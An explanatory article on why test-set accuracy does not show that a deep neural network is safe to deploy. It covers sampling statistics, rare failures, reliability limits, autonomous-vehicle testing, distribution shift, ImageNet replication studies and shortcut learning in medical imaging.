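# Why test-set performance does not establish that a deep neural network is safe to deploy, and how adversarial examples can expose its flaws

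## What does a test score measure, and what does it leave out?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In an image classifier, the input is a photograph, stored as numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel, and the output is a list of scores, one for each category. The network is called "deep" because it has many layers of arithmetic between input and output. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results on. The network's answer is the category with the highest score.

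A network learns to tell a dog from a wolf through training, without anyone writing down the rule. Its weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them using a training set, a large collection of examples that people have labeled with the right answers. The program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a single number for how wrong the network's answers were. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that number, and changes the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The resulting rule is spread across the weights, and nobody can read it the way a programmer reads ordinary code.

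A large network can memorise its training examples, even those with wrong labels, so a high score on them is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples, called the test set, out of training and run the finished network on them. The network's accuracy is the share of test examples it labels correctly. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories, and researchers commonly report accuracy on a fixed set of 50,000 pictures, 50 per category.

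Extending a result from those 50,000 pictures to pictures in general requires assuming that the examples are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. (Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*). Imagine a vast urn of labelled photographs. "Identically distributed" means that every training and test photograph comes from the same urn, so each sort of picture has the same chance of appearing in either set. "Independent" means that one draw doesn't change the chances of the next. A test set containing thirty frames of a single video would violate this condition. When both conditions hold, the test set is a fair sample of the urn and ordinary polling statistics apply.

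Developers usually judge a network by its score on such a sample. In the abstract of the workshop version of *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) write that "A model performing well on a test set does not imply safety in deployment", where the network receives inputs the developers did not choose. They argue that test sets do not typically reveal a network's reliance on spurious cues, its behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input, or its weakness against inputs built to make it fail.

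Casper and colleagues claim only that a high test score does not establish that a network is safe. A network with a high score may still be perfectly safe, and a low score is a good reason not to deploy one. How much a high score does establish is mostly a question of arithmetic.

### What the score establishes

Suppose a network classifies 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly. The usual 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is

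0.95 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) = 0.95 ± 0.0043,

or about 94.6% to 95.4%. If the developers drew a fresh test set many times over and computed the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true accuracy, meaning the share the network would get right on the whole urn. The leftover uncertainty is sampling error. It shrinks with the square root of the sample, so halving it takes four times as many images.

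That information is enough to distinguish this network from a rival that scores 93%. Goodfellow relies on scores of this kind when he says that machine learning began to reach human-level performance on several benchmark tasks in about 2013, though he adds that the benchmarks are not well suited to comparisons with people. The interval also assumes that the developers did not use the same test images to pick the best of many candidate networks. If they did, the chosen network's score would be partly luck.

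But the ±0.4-point interval describes only an average over the population the test images were drawn from, and that average can hide a higher error rate on a single category. Each ImageNet category has only fifty test images, and a network that gets all fifty right could still have a true error rate of nearly 6% on that category. The interval also no longer applies if users send in photographs of a kind that the test set lacks, which is a case of distribution shift.

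### Failures too rare for the test to contain

For safety, the failures of most interest are often ones that never occurred in the test at all. Suppose some dangerous failure, such as labelling a pedestrian as empty road, turned up zero times in n independent trials. If its true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence the tester can rule out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

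n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three: n trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n.

A network that makes no errors on 50,000 test images could still have a failure rate as high as 6 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, sixty times the size of the ImageNet validation set. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

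Suppose a network has a flaw, a lasting property that makes it fail on a whole class of inputs. For example, it might fail whenever a particular sticker is in view, and the sticker might appear in one input in a million. The chance that a 50,000-image test set contains the sticker at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^50,000, or about 5%, so the test would miss the flaw about 95% of the time. In a service that handles a million inputs a day, the sticker would appear about once a day on average, and the chance of a week without it is below one in a thousand.

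Even the one test in twenty that happens to include an input that triggers the flaw would do little to reveal it. One more error in 50,000 lowers accuracy by 0.002 percentage points, roughly a hundredth of the sampling error for a test of that size. At 95% accuracy, it would be one of about 2,500 wrong answers, and nothing would identify it as a sign of a lasting flaw.

All this assumes that inputs arrive by chance. Goodfellow points out that an attacker who has found a single mistake can send the same input every time, so the one-in-a-million flaw makes the system fail every time.

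### Errors that differ in cost

Accuracy counts every error equally. Casper and colleagues mention that autonomous vehicles need to tell red traffic lights from yellow ones. In an accuracy figure, mistaking a red light for a yellow one counts the same as assigning a terrier to the wrong breed. Goodfellow recommends choosing between models by the consequences they will have in actual use, but then assumes, "to simplify the discussion", that all errors are equally serious. This simplification is common, but it leaves out most of the safety problem. The quantity that matters for safety is closer to expected harm, which is the probability of each kind of error times the harm it does, summed over all kinds.

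Accuracy and expected harm can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose network A is right 95% of the time and makes only trivial errors, each doing 1 unit of harm. Its expected harm is 0.05 per input. Network B is right 97% of the time, and most of its errors are just as trivial, but a few are grave and do 1,000 units of harm each. B does more harm than A if it makes grave errors on more than about one input in 50,000. At that rate, a test set of 50,000 images would contain, on average, only one of the errors that determine which network is safer, and there is about a 37% chance that it would contain none.

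The figure of 1,000 is invented, and having to invent it is part of the difficulty. A test label records what is in the picture, but not the harm from a wrong answer, which depends on how the rest of the system uses that answer.

### The limits of proof by testing

Reliability engineers worked through this arithmetic long before deep learning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software for uses such as aircraft control, where the failure probability typically must be 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli remark that budgets rarely allow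 more than ten. Even then, one observed failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

The method remains impractical even if engineers repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

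An image classifier avoids part of this problem because a computer can run images through it far faster than a camera would deliver them. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system that receives one input a day in use but can be tested at ten a second, which reduces the expected test time to 1.3 years. They also warn that someone must decide whether each answer was correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. For a classifier, most of the effort probably goes into collecting three million new images, representative of those it will receive in deployment, and labelling every one correctly, rather than into running them.

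Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived a similar limit in a different way. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without failure. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that it survives a further t hours is t₀/(t + t₀). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has a one-in-two chance of surviving another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of surviving another 9,000. For civil airliners, regulators and engineers most often quote a figure of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. To put even the median time to failure at 10⁹ hours, the observer would need to see 10⁹ hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

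An observer may have an opinion about a system's reliability before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. They found that this person essentially has to believe in the million hours beforehand. The test adds almost nothing, so the confidence comes from whatever justified the prior belief. In older branches of engineering, that can be a well-understood theory, a wide safety margin or a long line of similar designs. They thought such support was much weaker for complex software, and it is hard to see why it should be stronger for a network whose rule nobody designed.

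Very reliable systems are still possible. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. The evidence for that reliability came from many copies in service. They doubted that anyone could have had the same confidence before release. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing, while another part recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

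### The same limits on the road

The same statistics apply to road tests of autonomous vehicles, although these test the whole vehicle, of which neural networks are only a part. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety against the record of American drivers in 2013. The years in brackets are for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, and every row uses 95% confidence.

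| Outcome, with the human rate per 100 million miles | Miles to show, with no failures at all, a rate no higher than this | Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% lower, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths: 1.09 | 275 million (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injuries: 77 | 3.9 million (2 months) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
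| Reported crashes: 190 | 1.6 million (1 month) | 51 million (2.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The first column of mileages comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. In every column, worse outcomes are rarer and require longer tests. The problems of unequal harm and rare failures therefore occur together, and the errors that account for most of the expected harm tend to be those with the fewest examples in a test.

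*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that these mileage estimates rest on the Gaussian, or normal, distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution, and it matters little for the 8.8 and 11 billion, which each assume nearly a hundred deaths. It matters for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers. If the true death rate were 80% lower, the Gaussian formula would give only 78 million miles, too few to expect even one death. The binomial calculation would still give 275 million, so the correction increases the required mileage.

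Ten years on, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has driven about that far. It had logged 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). That is plenty for measuring the more common outcomes. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, put the reduction at 81% over about 50 million miles. That distance is well short of the 161 million miles in the table, but a difference of 80% is much easier to detect than one of 20%. In Austin, the same study found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, though the institute called that sample relatively small.

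Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for statistically significant results on deaths, which is the reason it gives for not reporting fatal crashes as a separate category. The company bases its case for release on a structured argument about design, simulation and testing, made before deployment, and uses crash statistics as a check afterwards. Kalra and Paddock expected developers to be in roughly this position, since the miles accumulate only once the cars are in service. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, cautions that aggregate safety dashboards can work as public relations that plays down edge cases.

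Collecting the three million labelled images, or driving the eleven billion miles, would solve only the problem of too small a sample. A deliberate search for failures can reduce that problem with less testing, but it requires further assumptions. More of the same sampling does not help when the inputs themselves change. The cities in Waymo's figures see no significant snow, so another hundred million miles there would measure performance on dry streets more precisely but leave winter driving as uncertain as before. More sampling also does not help when the network has learned a wrong rule that gives right answers throughout the test distribution, for instance because a certain background always accompanies a certain object. Every further image from that distribution will fit both the wrong rule and the right one.

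## What happens when inputs in use differ from the test set?

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a network receives in deployment come from a different distribution than its training and test sets. Under such a shift, a high test score does not guarantee any minimum accuracy in deployment.

In the simplest kind of shift, the objects stay the same but the recording conditions change. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue slides differently, for example, so the same kind of tumour can look different in slides from a new hospital. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ImageNet-C, a test set that imitates such changes by adding noise, blur and weather effects to ImageNet photographs.

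In a second kind of shift, the examples in each class look the same as before, but some classes become more or less common. Suppose a network detects a disease in 90% of sick patients and correctly gives 90% of healthy patients a negative result. If half the patients in the test set are sick, nine in ten of its positive results are correct. In a screening clinic where one patient in a hundred is sick, only about one in twelve positive results is correct. The network's accuracy is 90% in both places, so measuring accuracy would not reveal this drop.

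Inputs in deployment can also combine familiar things in new ways. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives the example of a cow on a beach, which a network labels an orca because of the background. ObjectNet, another test set for ImageNet networks, consists of crowdsourced photographs with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

Real shifts usually mix all of these. Moving a camera trap to a new forest changes the lighting, the background and probably the balance of species. Everyday photographs also tend to be less tidy than those in test sets. Goodfellow used his phone to photograph an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model tagged the picture only as "material". His family could tell it was fruit, though they weren't sure it was an apple.

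### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to make the shift as small as possible by following the original procedure to build a new test set, ImageNetV2. They took candidate photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had, and kept to a similar upload period. They then showed paid online workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select those that belonged to a named category. For each category, Recht and colleagues chose ten pictures whose selection frequencies (the share of workers who selected each picture) matched those of the original set, for a total of 10,000.

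Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best network and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, an influential early deep network. Sampling error on 10,000 images is far too small to explain the fall.

Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse of the old test set was probably not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Researchers had compared networks on the same images for nearly a decade, and some of the progress could have been luck with those particular pictures. If that explained the drop, the newest networks, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the order of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had inflated every network's score by a similar amount.

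The researchers suspected the new pictures were slightly harder to classify, and tested this by drawing three test sets from the same pool of candidates. All the pictures had correct labels.

| How the researchers chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
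| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest selection frequencies in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

One decision about data cleaning changed average accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest post-AlexNet networks tested.

The 11.7-point drop in the first row is still puzzling, because the new pictures had roughly the same selection frequencies as the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to measurement noise. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so its selection frequency was a rough estimate. The Flickr pool contained more doubtful pictures than ImageNet, which its creators had already cleaned, so a high estimate for a Flickr picture was more likely to be due to luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each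 picture to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain about 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the drop.

This correction weakens the claim that networks fail on a faithful copy of their own test, because the copy wasn't quite faithful. It is less reassuring about deployment, where nobody selects users' photographs to match the test set. A careful team tried to remove a difference in picture quality and believed it had succeeded, but the difference that remained seems to have lowered accuracy by about eight points.

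### Photographs chosen because a network fails on them

Researchers can also deliberately collect photographs that are hard to classify. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from unmodified pictures on Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They used 200 ImageNet categories different enough that confusing two of them would be a serious mistake, more like taking a Persian cat for a candle than mixing up two breeds of terrier.

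The researchers filtered the pictures with two versions of ResNet-50, a standard network. They discarded a picture if either network classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same misclassification could appear, then picked clear, unambiguous photographs by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the filter and 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated misclassifications. The researchers chose 80 of these for ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 pictures in total.

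This selection guarantees a low score for the networks used to filter the pictures. Even for other networks, a score of 2% does not imply a 98% failure rate in use. The filtering kept only about one in a thousand of the dragonfly pictures, so the score cannot be used to estimate how often a network would fail on ordinary photographs.

Other networks failed on the same pictures, which is more informative. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, scored about 2%, and a larger ResNet scored 6.1%. Ordinary classifiers usually get 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures from these categories. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students got about 90% of ImageNet-A right. So people could recognize the pictures, and networks with different designs evidently shared flaws. Pre-training a ResNet-50 on about 14 million labelled pictures, roughly ten times the usual number,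 raised its score from 2.17% to 11.41%. The best result Hendrycks and colleagues reported for DeiT, which uses a newer design called a vision transformer, was 28.2%.

Those results go up to about 2021, and today's models may do better. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, often train on much larger and more varied collections. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting how a network will perform on shifted data, still found that most of the models in its pool did poorly on ImageNet-A, though the strongest models could do far better. One prediction method, MaNo, was bad at ranking most of the models on ImageNet-A but good at ordering those it had placed in the top tenth.

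Even a near-perfect score on ImageNet-A would be limited evidence of safety, because its pictures are a fixed collection filtered against one old network. A new network could have flaws that those pictures don't expose. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, MIT researcher Olawale Salaudeen objects more generally to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment, and says that some critical situations call for more robust models.

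A network would do less damage on unfamiliar inputs if it could flag them for a person to decide. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined 56 ImageNet models to see whether the more accurate ones are better at flagging such inputs. More accurate models tended to be better at it up to the 76.19% accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was close to zero (−0.082). A developer who improves a good network's test score therefore cannot assume that it will also get better at flagging unfamiliar inputs.

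### A pedestrian outside a crossing

Uber's self-driving test cars also relied on a person to take over as the last safeguard. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

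The car's sensors (radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 100 metres in that time, much more than it needs to stop on a dry road. But the software "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path", according to the NTSB, quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software changed its classification of her several times and did not predict she would cross because she was not at a crosswalk.

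*Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the crash, reports that the software reset its tracking of her each time the label changed, so it had no continuous record of her movement towards the car's path. About 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to swerve around what it had classified as a stationary object. Moments later the lidar identified a moving bicycle on a collision course, and the software dropped the plan. Uber's developers had disabled the car's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically, so the car only slowed gradually. The software alerted the safety driver about 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been watching a video on a mobile device (Fortune, 2019).

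The perception software was at fault because it failed to identify a pedestrian, though a car can stop for an object in its lane without labelling it correctly. The tracking resets, the missing emergency braking and the reliance on one inattentive driver were faults in the surrounding system. Testing an image classifier on labelled photographs could have exposed the labelling errors but not these other faults.

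The situation was also fairly ordinary. The nearest crosswalk was 360 feet away, and pedestrians had crossed that stretch before, according to Streetsblog California (2019). Uber's software did not allow for such crossings. The investigators also found that the test programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is some evidence of a repair, but the developers already knew which case they had to get right, so it does not show how the new software would handle other situations that nobody had thought to include.

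### Accuracy on the line

Good evidence suggests that test scores remain useful under distribution shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on ordinary test sets with their accuracy on shifted ones. They plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy, scaling both axes with the probit transform, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1).

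On many shifts the dots lay almost exactly on a straight line. R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when every dot lies on the line, was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite photographs taken years after the training images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved its dot along the line but not off it. For these shifts, the test score was a good guide to which model would do better in the new setting.

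Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of how such a line could arise. Give each network a skill s and each picture a difficulty τ, and let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A harder test set has a higher mean difficulty, μ. If the spread of difficulties stays the same, every network's position on the bell curve falls by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. The ImageNetV2 figures roughly fit this pattern. The best network fell from 0.95 to 0.59 on the probit scale, and AlexNet fell from 0.16 to −0.15, so each lost about a third of a unit.

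Recht and colleagues present this only as an illustration, but it shows that a reliable ranking requires pictures that are hard for one network to be hard for the others too. That would not hold if a visual cue helped a network in one place and misled it in another.

Even when test accuracy correctly ranks networks by their accuracy in deployment, it does not limit how much harm they could do. Two networks that score 95% and 97% on the test set could score 60% and 65% in deployment. The ranking would be correct, but both networks might be unsafe to use. Developers need labelled examples from the new setting to find out whether accuracy there has a linear relationship with test accuracy, and what that relationship is. Accuracy also does not measure how much harm each error does.

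Theory gives only a weak bound on how much a network's accuracy can change between the test set and deployment. The difference in accuracy between two distributions is at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of inputs. If that distance is 0.6, a network with 95% test accuracy could have any accuracy from 35% to 100% in deployment. For photographs from a new camera, the distance could easily be close to 1, and the bound would then allow any accuracy.

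Miller and colleagues found a medical case in which accuracy on familiar data did not predict how networks ranked on new data. They trained networks to detect breast cancer in tissue slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from a hospital not included in the training data. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Strong data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, reduced this variation but did not eliminate it.

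Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later found several real datasets on which networks with better test scores did worse under shift (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*). They point out that researchers who keep only the models with the best test scores will never notice this, because they discard the lower-scoring models that do better under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to reverse the correlation between test accuracy and accuracy under shift. Roughly, a network can fit a wrong label by giving weight to irrelevant details. Relying on them may do little harm on the original distribution but a lot when the details change.

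Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the largest exceptions so far in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They asked whether a strong overall correlation between test accuracy and accuracy on shifted inputs could hide groups of inputs on which models with better test scores do worse. They recorded which models classified each shifted example correctly, then used an algorithm called OODSelect to search for the subset of a given size on which accuracy correlated most negatively with the ordinary test score.

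In one study of chest X-rays, researchers trained 1,800 models on images from several hospital systems and tested them on 71,433 images from another. Across the models, accuracy on test images from the training hospitals had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all the new images. On a subset of 55,000 new images, about 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the ordinary test tended to do worse on this subset. The overall correlation can still be positive because large gains on the remaining images can outweigh small losses on the subset. If a better network loses one percentage point on 77% of the images but gains ten on the other 23%, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points.

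Because the algorithm looks for negative correlations, it might find them in noise. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by checking the result on models they had not used to choose the subset. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images showed only a weak positive one, so general difficulty did not explain the negative correlations either. The size of the effect varied widely. On a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only about 6% of the images.

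Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the paper, told MIT EECS that the best model on average "could be the worst model" for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. That is somewhat stronger than a negative correlation, which describes a tendency across many models and does not by itself mean that the best model on average does worst on the new data. But even with only a negative correlation, a hospital that chose the model with the highest average could be choosing one that does worse for an identifiable group of patients. In this study, X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest cavity.

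It remains unclear how common such reversals are in deployment. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the lines look reliable partly because popular benchmarks leave out shifts in which a misleading cue changes, and the lines would not hold under those shifts. If so, the straight lines are weaker evidence than their number suggests. But subsets that researchers find by searching for reversals cannot show how often reversals occur either.

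In a hypothetical example from MIT EECS, one hospital's X-rays carry an irrelevant marking that tends to accompany a certain disease, and a second hospital does not use the marking. Among networks trained at the first hospital, those that rely most on the marking could have the best test scores but miss the most cases at the second.

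## Can a network pass its test by following the wrong rule?

At the first hospital in that example, a network that relies on the marking can score as well as one that relies on signs of disease. The same can happen with any test set. Many functions fit the training examples, and many of those also give the same answers on the test examples, so the score is not enough to determine which one the network has learned.

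Suppose a developer wants a network that tells cows from camels. In the developer's pictures, every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. The developer splits the pictures at random into a training set and a test set. The network could learn to answer "cow" when a picture contains a cow, or when it contains grass. Either rule would score 100% on both sets, but the grass rule would fail on a picture of a cow on a beach.

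Real collections are less tidy, but a few exceptions don't help much. For any two rules f and g, the gap in accuracy is at most the share of inputs on which they disagree:

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f(x) ≠ g(x)).

If one picture in 10,000 has an animal on the wrong ground, a perfect cow rule scores only 0.01 percentage points higher than a perfect grass rule, or about five pictures in a test set of 50,000. A cow rule that sometimes fails on a blurred or distant animal could easily score lower than the grass rule, and a developer who chose by score would then pick the grass rule.

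### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call the grass rule a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails when the conditions change. Rules that fit the training set but do poorly on an ordinary test set have overfitted. The rules that do well on both include shortcuts and the intended solution, and only a test on data from different conditions can separate them.

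A toy experiment used small pictures of stars and moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would pass an ordinary test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A standard three-layer network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes.

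Nothing in the training data favoured shape over position, so which one the network learned depended on its design. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. The training method also matters, because once one cue has removed nearly all the error, little error remains to push the network towards the others.

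Larger networks trained on photographs show similar behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that labelled a green hillside with no animals on it "herd of grazing sheep", and networks that classified an image of a cat as an elephant after researchers gave the cat the texture of elephant skin. BERT, a widely used language model, did better than chance at picking the right line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not". Networks can also rely on patterns that people can barely see.

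Using the background can be reasonable, since grass is evidence of cows and people also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". But the developer of a cow detector presumably wants it to work on a beach, and people lose much less accuracy than networks do when the usual background is missing.

### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

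The best-documented shortcuts come from medicine. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's patient network as an outside test. The share of X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

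The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

A model could get most of that 0.931 without knowing anything about pneumonia. A rule that simply ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861. Roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and roughly 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. If we pick one pneumonia case and one other X-ray at random, about 73% of the time the case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays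 come from the same hospital and the rule ties them, which counts as half right and brings the total to about 0.86.

The network's AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone, both far below its score on the two combined. Its AUC in Indiana was slightly higher than at either training hospital, so it hadn't become worse at finding pneumonia there. The combined test score had been misleading from the start, because the network earned much of it by telling the two hospitals apart.

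To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training groups that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. Each group had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They trained a network on each group, then tested it on new patients from the same group and on the Indiana X-rays.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients from the same group | AUC in Indiana |
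|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A developer choosing among these five networks by their ordinary test scores would have picked the one that did worst at the new hospital, in Indiana. The network with the lowest test score did best there. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by nearly 0.1 either way, but the gaps between the two AUCs in the unbalanced groups are too large to be due to chance.

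A network can apparently use most parts of an X-ray to identify the hospital it came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right was a strong clue, but on average, nearly three-quarters of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

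The problem would have remained even with data from a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

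Datasets assembled during the pandemic made shortcuts even easier to learn. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied the approach of several recently published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, came from one online collection, and the negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

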